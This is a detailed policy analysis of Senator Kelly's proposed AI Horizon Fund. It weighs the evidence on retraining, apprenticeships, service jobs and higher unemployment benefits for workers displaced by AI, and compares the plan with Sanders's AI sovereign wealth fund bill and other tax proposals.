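Automatic spending would not fully protect the programs from an administration that opposed them. In April 2025 the Trump administration canceled nearly $400 million in grants from AmeriCorps, the federal national service agency, although Congress had already provided the money. A court later ordered the administration to restore grants in the states that had sued, but by then many AmeriCorps members had stopped serving.

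How the fund would handle a shortfall in tax revenue is also unconfirmed. A trust fund can spend only what it has unless a law lets it borrow. Without that power, Congress would have to cut the programs, raise the taxes or add general revenue.

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is a discouraging precedent. A tax on coal pays for its benefits to miners with lung disease, and the fund can borrow from the Treasury when the tax falls short. It has borrowed heavily since it began in the late 1970s. Congress forgave part of the debt in 2008 and refinanced the rest, but the fund still owed more than $4 billion in 2019. Coal production had shrunk while the government still owed benefits to miners who had fallen ill decades earlier.

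If a recession left Kelly's fund short of money, training would be the easiest thing to cut, because an agency can award fewer grants, while unemployed workers would probably have a legal right to their benefits. The bill could prevent such cuts by reserving some money for training.

### Who would control the money?

The fund's council would include people from labor, higher education and workforce development. It is unconfirmed how many seats the council would have, how long members would serve, who would appoint them, and whether the council would choose which programs get money or only give advice.

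Social Security's trustees publish a yearly report on the program's finances but cannot change anyone's benefits. By contrast, the board of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which Congress created in 2010, decides which medical studies to fund. A fee on health plans pays for most of the institute's work. The law reserves board seats for groups such as patients, doctors and insurers, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, appoints most of the members. If Kelly wants a council that decides what to fund, the institute is probably the closest model.

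If the council were part of the government and awarded grants itself, the Constitution would probably require the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint its members. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that officials appointed by congressional leaders could not enforce election law, but those leaders could still appoint a council that only gave advice. The medical institute's members can be appointed differently because it is a nonprofit corporation outside the government.

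A council with real power would therefore probably depend on the president's cooperation. A president who disliked the fund could leave seats empty or choose members who wanted the fund to do little. An advisory council would be easier to keep independent, but the Labor Department could ignore its advice.

Conflicts of interest are likely. Universities and unions have expertise in training, but they also run courses and apprenticeships that the fund might pay for. The council could require members to sit out decisions about their own organizations. A harder problem is that nearly every member might gain from a bigger training budget, whichever organization got the grant.

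Roll Call's brief list of council members does not mention employers, though the bill may include them. Under the existing training law, businesspeople must hold a majority of the seats on local workforce boards. A council that did not know what kinds of workers companies planned to hire could easily pay for the wrong courses, though Kelly may reasonably want workers to have more influence than those boards give them.

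The council may also have to track what AI can do. Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, said in an endorsement published by Senator Kelly that the bill would ensure "consistent monitoring of AI advancements". He did not say who would do the monitoring. A council of AI experts would be well suited to it, and the monitoring would be useful if the council could stop paying for training in work that AI had taken over.

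### Does retraining work?

Lewis said the bill would provide training and job opportunities for apprentices, new and existing workers, and entrepreneurs. He wanted these opportunities to reach tribal workers too. Whether the money would go to workers, colleges or employers is unconfirmed, and the choice could greatly affect the results.

The best test of the current federal system gives little support for just offering more course vouchers. Mathematica, a research firm, evaluated the Adult and Dislocated Worker programs for the Labor Department in 28 randomly chosen areas. It randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one career counseling, and the third could get counseling and money for training.

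In 2017 Mathematica reported that access to counseling raised earnings by 7 to 20 percent over 30 months, depending on the data source. Access to training money did not raise them further. But many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the groups differed less in how much training they got than the trial's design suggests. Thirty months is also a short time to judge training, because people earn less while they study. The trial suggests that the fund should pay for counselors before it pays for a large number of new vouchers, though it does not show that training is useless.

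Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Kelly criticized in his roadmap, is a closer comparison because it served people who had lost their jobs to a large economic change. It paid for long courses and gave people an income while they took them. In 2012 Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs. The researchers had not assigned people at random, so participants may have had worse prospects to begin with.

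The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in a 2018 study of about 300,000 displaced workers. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Hyman compared workers who got in partly because of a lenient investigator with similar workers who didn't get in. Workers in the program gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. By the tenth year, they were no longer earning more per year than the other workers.

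Hyman's method is more convincing, so the program was probably better than its reputation. The gain depended partly on people being able to afford months or years without full pay. Under Kelly's bill, higher unemployment benefits would last 26 weeks, which is long enough for a short certificate but not nearly enough for a two-year nursing degree. The training grants would need to cover living costs if Kelly wanted displaced workers to take longer courses.

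How much training raises earnings also depends on what people study. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) followed displaced workers in Washington state who went to community college. A year of courses in technical subjects, math or science raised long-term earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. A year of less technical courses raised them by only 3 or 4 percent.

### Training with an employer at the end

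The strongest results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs in one industry. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022) reviewed randomized trials of four such programs and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after training, mainly by moving people into better-paying industries and occupations. The programs worked closely with employers, taught workplace habits as well as technical skills, and helped with problems such as child care that might cause people to drop out.

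These programs also chose their students carefully. In WorkAdvance, one of the four, only about one in five applicants met the requirements and enrolled. The results therefore describe people the staff already thought could finish the course and get hired. A much larger program would have to accept people less likely to do either.

Year Up, another of the four, is probably the best model for Kelly. It gives low-income people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship at a company, and pays them a stipend throughout. In a randomized trial in eight cities, Abt Associates found that several years later, participants still earned nearly $2,000 a quarter more than the comparison group. The program cost about $28,000 a person, and employers paid more than half of that because they wanted the interns.

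Training for a single industry does not always work. In the 2010s, federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants paid to train low-income people for health care jobs. A randomized trial with nearly 14,000 people found that participants completed more training than the comparison group but did not clearly earn more after three or six years. Many participants took short courses for low-paid jobs such as nursing assistant, and many in the comparison group found similar training without the program.

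The jointly designed industry courses in Kelly's roadmap resemble the successful programs, but it is unconfirmed whether the bill would require screening, close work with employers or help with child care. Without them, a grant program could share the successful programs' name but produce the same results as ordinary retraining.

The fund could copy the methods of WorkAdvance and Year Up, but because of AI it would often have to train people for different jobs. WorkAdvance got its largest gains at Per Scholas, a New York organization that trained people for entry-level technology jobs such as computer support. Year Up placed many of its students in technology and office jobs. These were good choices in the early 2010s, but they are close to the kinds of work in which the Stanford economists found young people losing ground.

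Training can also move jobs from one applicant to another without creating any. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France by varying the share of unemployed young graduates who got help finding work across 235 local areas. Those who got help found lasting jobs faster, but partly by taking jobs that other graduates nearby would have gotten, especially where jobs were scarce. Their advantage had mostly disappeared within a year. The program offered only job-search help, so training that teaches skills might do more. But if employers have decided to hire fewer beginners, training more people for the same openings will help less than the sectoral trials suggest.

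### Courses for people who still have jobs

AI literacy is the least tested part of Kelly's training plans. It usually means knowing what AI tools can do, how to use them at work and when to check their answers. No large trial appears to have tested whether a general AI course raises pay. States can already spend their federal training money on AI literacy courses, and the Labor Department encouraged them to do so in August 2025.

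These courses are cheap, and some would probably help people who have never used AI tools. But they go out of date quickly. A 2023 course on how to question a chatbot would be of little use to someone whose job now includes supervising AI agents. Warehouse workers and paralegals also need to know different things, so teaching AI within courses for particular occupations seems more sensible than giving everyone the same certificate.

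A different drawback of training people who already have jobs is that the government may pay for courses their employers would have bought anyway. A study of Michigan manufacturers by Harry Holzer and colleagues (1993) is fairly encouraging on this point. Companies greatly increased their training in the year they received a state grant, and the extra training stopped when the grant ended. They continued to waste less material afterward.

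Existing federal rules make employers share the cost of such training. Companies with 50 or fewer workers pay at least 10 percent, and those with more than 100 pay at least half. Whether Kelly's bill has a similar rule is unconfirmed. It should have one, particularly for large technology companies, which could otherwise pay the new taxes and then get some of the money back for training their own staff.

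### Apprenticeships need employers

Apprentices earn a wage while they learn, so an apprenticeship gives a beginner both training and a job. The amount the fund would spend on apprenticeships, and the conditions on that spending, are unconfirmed.

A 2012 Mathematica study of ten states estimated that people who started a registered apprenticeship, which meets federal or state standards, earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not. The estimate is based partly on comparing apprentices who stayed longer with those who left early. Those who stayed longer may have been more determined or had better employers, so the true effect may be smaller. But the estimated gain is large and employers pay the wages, so apprenticeships would be a good use of public money even if the true gain were much smaller.

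The main limitation of apprenticeships is that a company has to want an apprentice, even if the government pays for classroom teaching or gives the employer a subsidy. Electrical work and other building trades are a good place to expand apprenticeships while companies are putting up data centers. It would be much harder to persuade a software company to take on apprentices if it was cutting entry-level jobs because AI could do the work.

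Britain tried to increase apprenticeships with a tax on large employers. Since April 2017, companies with a payroll above £3 million have paid 0.5 percent of it as an apprenticeship levy, and they can get the money back by spending it on approved training. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in the 2016–17 academic year to about 376,000 the following year. Many employers spent the money on higher-level courses, often for staff they already had, and places for beginners fell most.

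New rules introduced with the levy also contributed to the drop. Unlike the levy, Kelly's taxes would not give companies individual accounts to spend. But the British experience is still a good reason to reserve part of the money for beginners, because an apprenticeship grant open to everyone could easily pay for a manager's business course.

### Would a service job lead to a career?

The bill's paid service jobs would probably include tutoring, elder care and child care, because Roll Call quoted bill text that refers to "communication, and relationship-based work". In his endorsement, Al Sharpton mentioned paid work "that carries a credential", so participants may also finish with a certificate. Wages, hours, age limits and eligible employers are unconfirmed.

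Maryland already runs a similar program. Its Service Year Option began in 2023 for young people who had recently finished high school. It pays at least $15 an hour for service work, plus $6,000 for those who complete the program, and it started with fewer than 300 members. A national program could become much larger, but it would take years to find the thousands of schools, clinics and charities needed to supervise beginners.

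Research on AmeriCorps provides more evidence about citizenship than about pay. Abt Associates followed members for eight years and compared them with people who had shown interest but not joined. Members were more active in their communities, and some groups of members were more likely to take public service jobs. These differences may partly reflect the kind of person who chooses to join.

Youth corps pay young people to do local service or conservation projects. A randomized trial from 1996 found that the corps increased employment, especially for young Black men, but another, published in 2011, found few lasting differences.

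Other evidence comes from paid work programs that are not called service. In the 1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave about a year of closely supervised work to four groups who had trouble finding jobs. A randomized trial found that mothers who had been on welfare for years earned more after the program ended, while young people who had dropped out of school did not. None of the groups resembled college graduates who cannot find a first office job. Graduates might do better afterward because they have more education, or gain less because they would have found work on their own.

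Under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973, the federal government funded a much larger program, which paid for about 750,000 public service jobs at its peak in 1978. Some cities used the money to pay for workers they would have hired anyway, and Congress ended the jobs program in the early 1980s. Economists disagreed about how often this had happened, but it did lasting damage to the program's reputation. AmeriCorps forbids organizations from replacing existing employees with members, and Kelly's program would need a similar rule. Without one, a school district could lay off a teaching assistant and use the fund to pay for a cheaper participant.

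Another difficulty is the pay in the permanent jobs at the end. Jobs for home health and personal care aides should be easy to find, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to add about 740,000 of them between 2024 and 2034, but the typical aide earned only about $35,000 in 2024. The typical registered nurse earned more than $90,000, but becoming one requires a nursing degree or diploma and a license. For someone who hoped to become a software developer, a year as an aide is a pathway to a good career only if the program also helps pay for the next qualification.

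The table shows roughly how many people $1 billion could help. The assumed cost of a service job is $40,000, made up of $25,500 in wages (1,700 hours at $15 an hour) and $14,500 for payroll taxes, supervision and training.

| Program | Approximate cost per person | People per $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WorkAdvance | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| Year Up | $28,000 | 36,000 |
| One-year service job | $40,000 | 25,000 |

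The first two costs are about a decade old, so $1 billion would now pay for fewer people than the table shows. If employers again paid half the cost of a program like Year Up, public money could pay for about twice as many. A service job is expensive, but most of the cost is the participant's wage, and the public gets a year of tutoring or care in return. Unlike a training course, it also gives someone a job at once, even if employers have stopped hiring.

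The fund should probably combine the two approaches by modeling its service jobs on Year Up. Participants would get several months of training, a placement with an employer that expects to hire, and a credential that other employers recognize. Hospitals and schools with persistent vacancies would be better hosts than charities with no permanent jobs. The bill's short description of the program would allow this design, but it is unconfirmed whether the grant conditions require it.

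### Help for people starting a business

It is not confirmed who would get money from the bill's entrepreneurship and small-business programs, or how much. The money could go to existing Small Business Development Centers, which offer free advice at nearly 1,000 locations, or to new grants or loans.

Free advice has a weak record of helping people who have lost a job. In the early 2000s, the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration ran Project GATE, which offered classes and counseling to people who wanted to start or improve a business. About 4,200 people applied, and researchers randomly chose half of them to receive the help. Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2015) found that the help temporarily made people who were unemployed when they applied more likely to own a business. Across all applicants, they found no effect on sales, earnings or the number of employees.

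An older experiment, in Massachusetts in the early 1990s, had better results. The state let some unemployed people collect their benefits while they started a business, and gave them training. Their total earnings rose. A similar experiment in Washington state, which offered a lump sum, increased self-employment without clearly raising total earnings.

Money to live on while starting a business may matter more than classes, but two small experiments from more than 30 years ago are not enough to be sure. Federal law already lets states pay unemployment benefits to people who are starting a business, but few states do. Kelly could use the fund to persuade more states to do so, which would cost less than creating a new program and would reach people who had lost their jobs. Business support would still do little for most displaced workers, because few want to run a company and many new businesses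 close within five years.

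## What would people who lose their jobs receive?

The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's earlier wage for 26 weeks, according to a single sentence in Roll Call. On a plain reading, a laid-off Arizonan who had earned $1,200 a week could receive $23,400 over those six months, about three times the most that Arizona now pays. It is unconfirmed whether states could keep their limits on weekly payments. If they could, the same worker might gain only a few hundred dollars.

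### How unemployment insurance works now

Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935 as a joint federal and state program. Federal law sets broad rules and pays for administration, while each state decides who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. Benefits therefore vary considerably from state to state, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

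Employers pay for regular benefits through state payroll taxes, and a few states tax workers as well. A company that lays off many people usually pays a higher rate later. States tax each worker's pay only up to an annual limit, which in 2025 was $8,000 in Arizona and more than $70,000 in Washington state.

The federal government also taxes employers 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. Employers get most of it back as a credit if their state's program meets federal requirements, so they normally pay $42 per worker instead of $420. States don't want their employers to lose the credit, so Congress can make states change their programs by changing the requirements.

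To qualify for unemployment benefits, people generally must have earned enough recently, have lost their job through no fault of their own and be looking for another. Most states aim to replace about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a weekly cap. In 2025 the cap was $235 in Mississippi and more than $1,000 in Massachusetts. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but about a dozen stop sooner, and Florida and North Carolina stop after 12 weeks when unemployment is low.

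Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment benefits at any given time. The rest include people who quit, are looking for a first job, have used up their benefits or never applied.

### A worker who earned $1,200 a week

The table applies state rules from 2025 to a worker with no children who had earned $1,200 a week for at least a year.

| | Weekly benefit | Maximum weeks | Total |
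| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 |
| Arizona | $320 | 24 | $7,680 |
| Massachusetts | $600 | 26 | $15,600 |
| New Jersey | $720 | 26 | $18,720 |
| Plain 75 percent rule | $900 | 26 | $23,400 |

Arizona's cap keeps its benefit low. The state's formula pays 4 percent of what a worker earned in their best recent quarter, which would be $624 a week for this worker, but the cap reduces that to $320. Massachusetts replaces half of wages, so the same worker would get $600, which is below that state's cap. New Jersey replaces 60 percent. Arizona limits benefits to 24 weeks, or 26 when its unemployment rate reaches 5 percent.

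Workers pay federal income tax on unemployment benefits, but not the 7.65 percent payroll tax they pay on wages. The $900 would therefore replace closer to 80 percent of this worker's take-home pay.

Gene Sperling, who endorsed the bill, said its benefits would be "substantial enough to support a worker's family", according to Senator Mark Kelly. That is plausible at $900 a week but not for low-paid workers. Someone who had earned $600 a week would get $450, equivalent to $23,400 a year, which is below the 2025 federal poverty line of $32,150 for a family of four. Extra money for each child would help such a family more than replacing a higher percentage of lost wages.

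### Would state caps still apply?

The cap on weekly benefits affects the result in this example more than anything else. If Arizona could keep its $320 limit, the bill would give the worker two more weeks of benefits, worth $640 in total, but would not increase the weekly amount.

Another Democratic bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), addresses the problem explicitly. Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced it in October, and it has one section on the minimum share of wages that states must replace and another on how high their caps must be. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) has the same two sections. Roll Call mentions only a minimum replacement rate in Kelly's bill. Its short news story could easily have left out a provision on caps, but without one, a 75 percent minimum would have little effect in Arizona.

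Congress would probably not want to abolish caps. Without a cap, a software developer who had earned $3,000 a week would get $2,250 a week, or $58,500 over 26 weeks, which is more than many people earn in a year of full-time work. A federal advisory council in the 1990s recommended that each state set its cap at two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average is about $1,350 in Arizona, the cap would be about $900, so the worker in the example would get the full 75 percent and the developer would get 30 percent.

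The phrase "for 26 weeks" is also ambiguous. Some states provide up to 26 weeks of benefits but give fewer to people who worked for only part of the previous year. Wyden's bill would require at least 26 weeks for everyone who qualifies, starting no later than January 2028. It is unconfirmed whether Kelly's bill would do the same or would only require states to offer 26 weeks to people with long work histories.

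A 75 percent rule also has to define the earlier wage. Suppose someone earned $1,200 a week but worked only half the year. A formula based on their best quarter would give them $900 a week, while one based on their average pay over the whole year would give $450.

### Who would qualify?

The bill probably covers unemployed workers in general, though its eligibility rules are unconfirmed. Roll Call does not say the increase is limited to people who lost their jobs to AI, and Al Sharpton's endorsement refers to people who lose work "through no fault of their own", which is close to the ordinary legal test for unemployment benefits. Kelly's floor speech, quoted by Blog for Arizona, promised support for "those whose jobs just disappear", which could mean all unemployed workers or only those displaced by AI.

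A program that covered everyone who was laid off would be much easier to run, because nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused a layoff. Making that decision would be harder than tracing layoffs to foreign competition, as Trade Adjustment Assistance required, especially when a company cut staff because it expected to use AI later. If benefits depended on the cause, two people laid off from the same office could also get very different benefits because their employer described the cuts differently.

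Fairness is also a good argument for general coverage. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Someone who loses a job because a factory closes still has to pay rent, just like someone replaced by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job losses does not justify inaction, and a general increase would be useful even if those losses stayed small.

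Gig workers would probably get nothing from the increase alone. States pay regular benefits to employees, and most rideshare drivers and freelancers count as independent contractors, whose clients pay no unemployment tax for them. For example, the increase would not help a freelance illustrator who loses clients to an image generator, even though AI has clearly displaced her.

Congress covered self-employed people in 2020 and 2021 through Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. States had no employer records for these people and at first relied heavily on applicants' own statements, which made fraud easy. The Government Accountability Office estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. A permanent program could check tax records but would take time to build.

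Recent graduates with no earlier wages would also get nothing. Others worked enough during college to qualify, but their benefit would be based on what they earned in a part-time campus or restaurant job. The bill's paid service jobs would help recent graduates more than these benefits would.

Blake reports that Wyden's bill includes a separate "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the regular system, including gig workers. No account of Kelly's bill describes anything similar. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* (Monroe, 2026) recommends that policymakers prepare for AI disruption by investing in programs that make households more economically resilient.

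### Who would pay the difference?

Roll Call lists higher unemployment benefits among the uses of the new tax revenue, so the AI Horizon Fund would presumably pay at least part of the increase. How the fund and the states would split the cost is unconfirmed.

If states kept paying what they pay now and the fund covered the rest, the least generous states would get the most federal money. For the worker in the example, the fund would pay $580 a week in Arizona and $180 in New Jersey. Employers in New Jersey might reasonably object to paying for benefits that the fund would cover in Arizona.

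A state could also cut its own benefit and leave the fund to make up the difference. Congress anticipated this in 2020, when it denied the $600 weekly supplement to any state that changed its formula to pay less. Kelly's bill would need a similar rule. A permanent rule would be harder to maintain, because a state could let inflation reduce the real value of its maximum benefit without changing any law.

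The alternative is to require states to pay the 75 percent themselves. Employers, including restaurants and builders that have nothing to do with AI, would then face higher payroll taxes. This would contradict Kelly's promise that big technology companies would pay. However, it would preserve a useful feature of the present system by still raising a company's tax when it lays off workers.

### Do higher benefits keep people out of work?

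The usual objection to higher benefits is that people take longer to find a job, and there is good evidence that they do. Card, Johnston, Leung, Mas and Pei (2015) studied claims in Missouri from 2003 to 2013. Benefits there rose with past wages up to a cap, so the economists could look for a sudden change in the length of claims at the cap. A 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened claims by about 3.5 percent before the Great Recession, and by 6.5 to 9 percent during the recession and its aftermath.

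Raising a benefit from 50 to 75 percent of wages is a 50 percent increase. If the Missouri results applied to a change that large, a 15-week claim would grow by two and a half weeks in normal times and by five to seven weeks in a bad labor market. The Arizona worker's increase, from $320 to $900, is so far outside the study's range that any prediction would be a guess.

The $600 weekly supplements, which lasted from late March to July 2020, had a smaller effect on how quickly people found work than such studies would suggest. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that 76 percent of eligible workers could get more from unemployment benefits than from their old jobs. Ganong and colleagues (2024) examined bank records and found that the supplements greatly increased spending but only slightly reduced the rate at which people found work. This suggests that money was not the main thing keeping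 people out of work.

In June 2021, 22 states did roughly the reverse and ended the remaining pandemic benefits early. Coombs and colleagues (2022) compared unemployed people in those states with similar people elsewhere. By early August, the share receiving benefits fell by 35 percentage points more in the states that stopped early, but the share with jobs rose by only 4.4 points more. About eight people lost benefits for each additional person who found work. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, earnings rose by $14, and spending fell by $145.

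These results are reassuring, but they come from an unusual period when the supplements were temporary, many people expected their old employers to call them back, and some were afraid of catching the virus. A permanent 75 percent rule with unemployment at 4 percent could have effects closer to those in Missouri before the Great Recession.

Supporters of higher benefits can agree that they keep people unemployed longer but argue that this extra time is not mostly wasted. Chetty (2008) estimated that about 60 percent of the effect of benefits on time out of work comes from giving people cash they would otherwise lack. Without savings, people have to take the first job available instead of waiting for a suitable one. To the extent that benefits let poorer workers search the way richer ones already do, the extra weeks are part of the program's purpose.

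The gains in household spending are well established. Gruber (1997) found that each additional 10 percentage points of wage replacement reduced the fall in a family's food spending by about 2.7 percent. Ganong and Noel (2019) found that spending fell by about 12 percent when benefits ran out, even though people could predict the date. This suggests that extending Florida's benefits from 12 weeks to 26 could matter as much as raising the weekly payment.

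There is less reason to expect that a longer search leads to a better job. Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that eligibility for nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent. A German study by Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016) found that longer eligibility slightly lowered pay, probably because people's prospects worsen while they are out of work. Both studies examined the duration of benefits, not their size, so they are only indirect evidence about a 75 percent rule.

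AI could make people even slower to return to work. Suppose AI has made a worker's skills less valuable, and the best job she can find pays $800 a week instead of her old $1,200. Taking it would leave her $100 a week worse off while her $900 benefit lasted. States can stop paying people who refuse "suitable" work, but they often let workers turn down large pay cuts at first. Wage insurance would address this more directly by topping up her pay in the new job.

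According to Blake, 26 weeks is also too short for many retraining courses, so Wyden's bill would offer up to 26 more weeks to people who are retraining. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies too.

The evidence supports a large increase where benefits are lowest. Arizona's $320 benefit replaces barely a quarter of the example worker's pay, and families cut spending sharply at that level. Raising New Jersey's benefit from $720 to $900 would help less and would bring it closer to what a new job might pay.

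### What might it cost?

No official cost estimate for the benefit increase appears to have been published. A rough estimate can start from 2025, when states paid about 1.6 million people in a typical week an average of about $480 each, or about $40 billion over the year. The average benefit replaced about 40 percent of earlier wages, which implies an average earlier wage of about $1,200 a week, the same as in the example.

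The table shows the extra cost of paying 75 percent, or $900, under different assumptions. None of the cases includes the cost of longer benefits in states that now stop paying before 26 weeks.

| Who gets the higher benefit | Extra cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone who now claims, with no caps | $35 billion |
| The same, if claims last 20 percent longer | $50 billion |
| Only people in layoffs that companies attribute to AI | $0.4 billion |

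The last row uses Goldman Sachs's count, which works out to about 60,000 layoffs a year, and assumes that each person claims benefits for 15 weeks. The true cost of a program limited to AI layoffs would be higher, because workers would have a strong reason to want AI named as the cause.

A general increase would cost more each year than the fund's $30 billion in starting money. Capping benefits at two-thirds of the average wage would save part of that by limiting payments to high earners, but higher benefits would also encourage more eligible people to apply. If the existing state caps still applied, the cost would be much lower, mainly because many workers in states like Arizona would get no increase.

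A recession would greatly increase the cost. Regular state benefits grew from about $32 billion in 2007 to about $80 billion in 2009, not counting the extra weeks that Congress added. A similar rise from today's level would raise the $35 billion to almost $90 billion a year.

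## How does the bill compare with other plans to tax AI or share its gains?

Kelly's bill is fairly moderate. It would tax large companies' revenue and profits without changing the companies' ownership, and it would spend most of the money on people who need work. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and make the government half owner of every large AI company. Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, a visiting fellow at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, have proposed some help for displaced workers that Kelly's bill appears to lack, but reports of their plan mention no new tax to pay for it.

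Three other Democrats have their own tax plans: Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts.

| Plan | What it would tax | Who would pay | Who would benefit | Government control of companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | Digital ads, AI use, excess profits | The largest technology companies | Displaced workers, beginners, small businesses | None reported |
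| Sanders | Ownership of AI companies | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | Everyone | Half the shares and votes, plus board seats |
| Casar | AI tokens | Unconfirmed | People who need jobs | None reported |
| Auchincloss | Digital ad revenue above $2.5 billion | The largest ad platforms | Probably schools and students | None reported |
| Warren | Data center energy, large fortunes, corporate profits | Data centers, the very rich, big corporations | Everyone, through health care, jobs and education | None reported |
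| Sperling and Leibenluft | No new tax reported | Unconfirmed | Displaced workers, employers that retrain staff | None reported |

### Where the plans fall among 34 possible taxes

Ramzanali sorts his 34 taxes into six groups and does not recommend any one of them. Ten would fall on data centers and ten on AI companies and their products. The rest cover chips, data, automation and general changes to the tax code.

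Kelly's three taxes fit best in the group on AI companies and products. His excess profits tax corresponds to the windfall profits tax on the list, and his AI-usage tax is closest to the token tax. His advertising tax best matches the digital services tax, the name European countries use for taxes on big online companies' revenue. The surveillance advertising tax is also a possible match, but it presumably covers ads that use personal data to target people, and no description of Kelly's tax limits it to those.

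Sanders, Casar and Auchincloss also chose from this group, while Warren's ideas belong with the data center taxes and the general reforms. None of the five chose an automation tax, such as a charge on employers for each worker they lay off. Such taxes would most directly target the harm Kelly describes, but hospitals and grocery chains would have to pay them too. Kelly has promised to tax Big Tech, so he has little reason to tax a supermarket for installing self-checkout machines.

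### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Sanders introduced S. 4825 on June 18, 2026. The bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) calls AI "a public resource" built on humanity's collective knowledge, a claim close to Kelly's first argument for his taxes. Sanders concludes from it that everyone should share the money. His model is Alaska, which used oil revenue to build a fund that paid each resident between $1,000 and $3,284 a year from 2022 to 2025.

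Companies would pay the tax in new stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would cut each existing owner's stake in half. The government would receive half of every class of stock, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

OpenAI could owe nothing under Kelly's excess profits tax while it loses money. Sanders's bill would solve this problem by taking half of the company's stock now, so the public would gain if OpenAI later became very profitable. The bill would clearly apply to Nvidia too, because it covers AI chips. It also covers large data centers, advanced robots, models that took at least 10 septillion calculations to train, and any business with "activities related to" AI data centers, which could include a construction company that builds them.

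The bill would also tax stock that a company issued later, although Roll Call described the tax as one-time. The company would owe the government another share for every share it sold to investors or gave to employees. This would make it much more expensive to raise money by selling stock.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first tax, so the government and the private owners each hold $100 billion. The company then sells $10 billion of new stock to build a data center. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is worth $210 billion and the government's half is worth $105 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $95 billion. They would break even only if the data center were worth $20 billion, twice its cost. A loan creates no new shares, so borrowing would avoid this problem, and the bill would therefore push AI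 companies toward debt.

Sanders's bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. Alphabet would have to split its AI from the search engine that depends on it. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after it agreed to do so in January 1982, so I doubt that any large technology company could meet the 90-day deadline.

### What would the government do with half the votes?

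A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up lists of candidates, the president would choose members from those lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission would put as many people on each company's board as the government's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that cost the company money.

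Half the votes is just short of a majority, but the commission would usually win because the other shareholders of a big public company almost never all vote the same way. It could press a company to delay a dangerous model or reconsider mass layoffs. Kelly's fund could do neither, because it would only collect money from the companies and spend it.

Supporters of free markets would object that investors will put less money into AI if the government takes half of every company that succeeds. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made a milder version of this argument against AI taxes in general, telling Roll Call, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." This argument is much stronger against Sanders's tax than against a small charge on ads, as the data center example suggests.

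Public ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest. It would write safety rules for companies while owning half of them, and a strict rule could reduce the payments that voters expected from the fund. The bill has sensible protections against corruption. Commissioners could not own AI stock or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, and they would have to publish their votes. These protections would not remove the government's own interest in high AI profits.

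Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, avoids much of this problem by generally holding no more than 10 percent of the votes in a company. It also spreads its money across thousands of companies in many industries, whereas Sanders's fund would hold half of each company in a single industry. If AI stocks crashed, payments from Sanders's fund could fall just as the technology industry was laying people off.

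Companies would probably also sue, arguing that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts usually reject that argument against ordinary taxes, but a forced transfer of half a company's stock would be a new test of it.

The bill's findings cite support from the industry. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund. The passages the bill quotes from these proposals don't mention giving up half of either company.

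### A dividend or a job?

The payments from Sanders's fund might also be smaller and less certain than the Alaskan example suggests. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus its running costs, but Congress would have to approve the spending. It could use the money for health care, education, housing and the environment as well as for direct payments.

Each $1 trillion of stock would provide $50 billion a year, or about $147 for each of roughly 340 million Americans if all of it went to direct payments. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would take $6.8 trillion of stock. The bill also says payments will not require the fund to sell its shares, but AI companies pay little in dividends; in 2025, Alphabet and Meta paid well under 1 percent of their share price. The commission would have to push companies to pay out much more, or the money would have to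 come from elsewhere.

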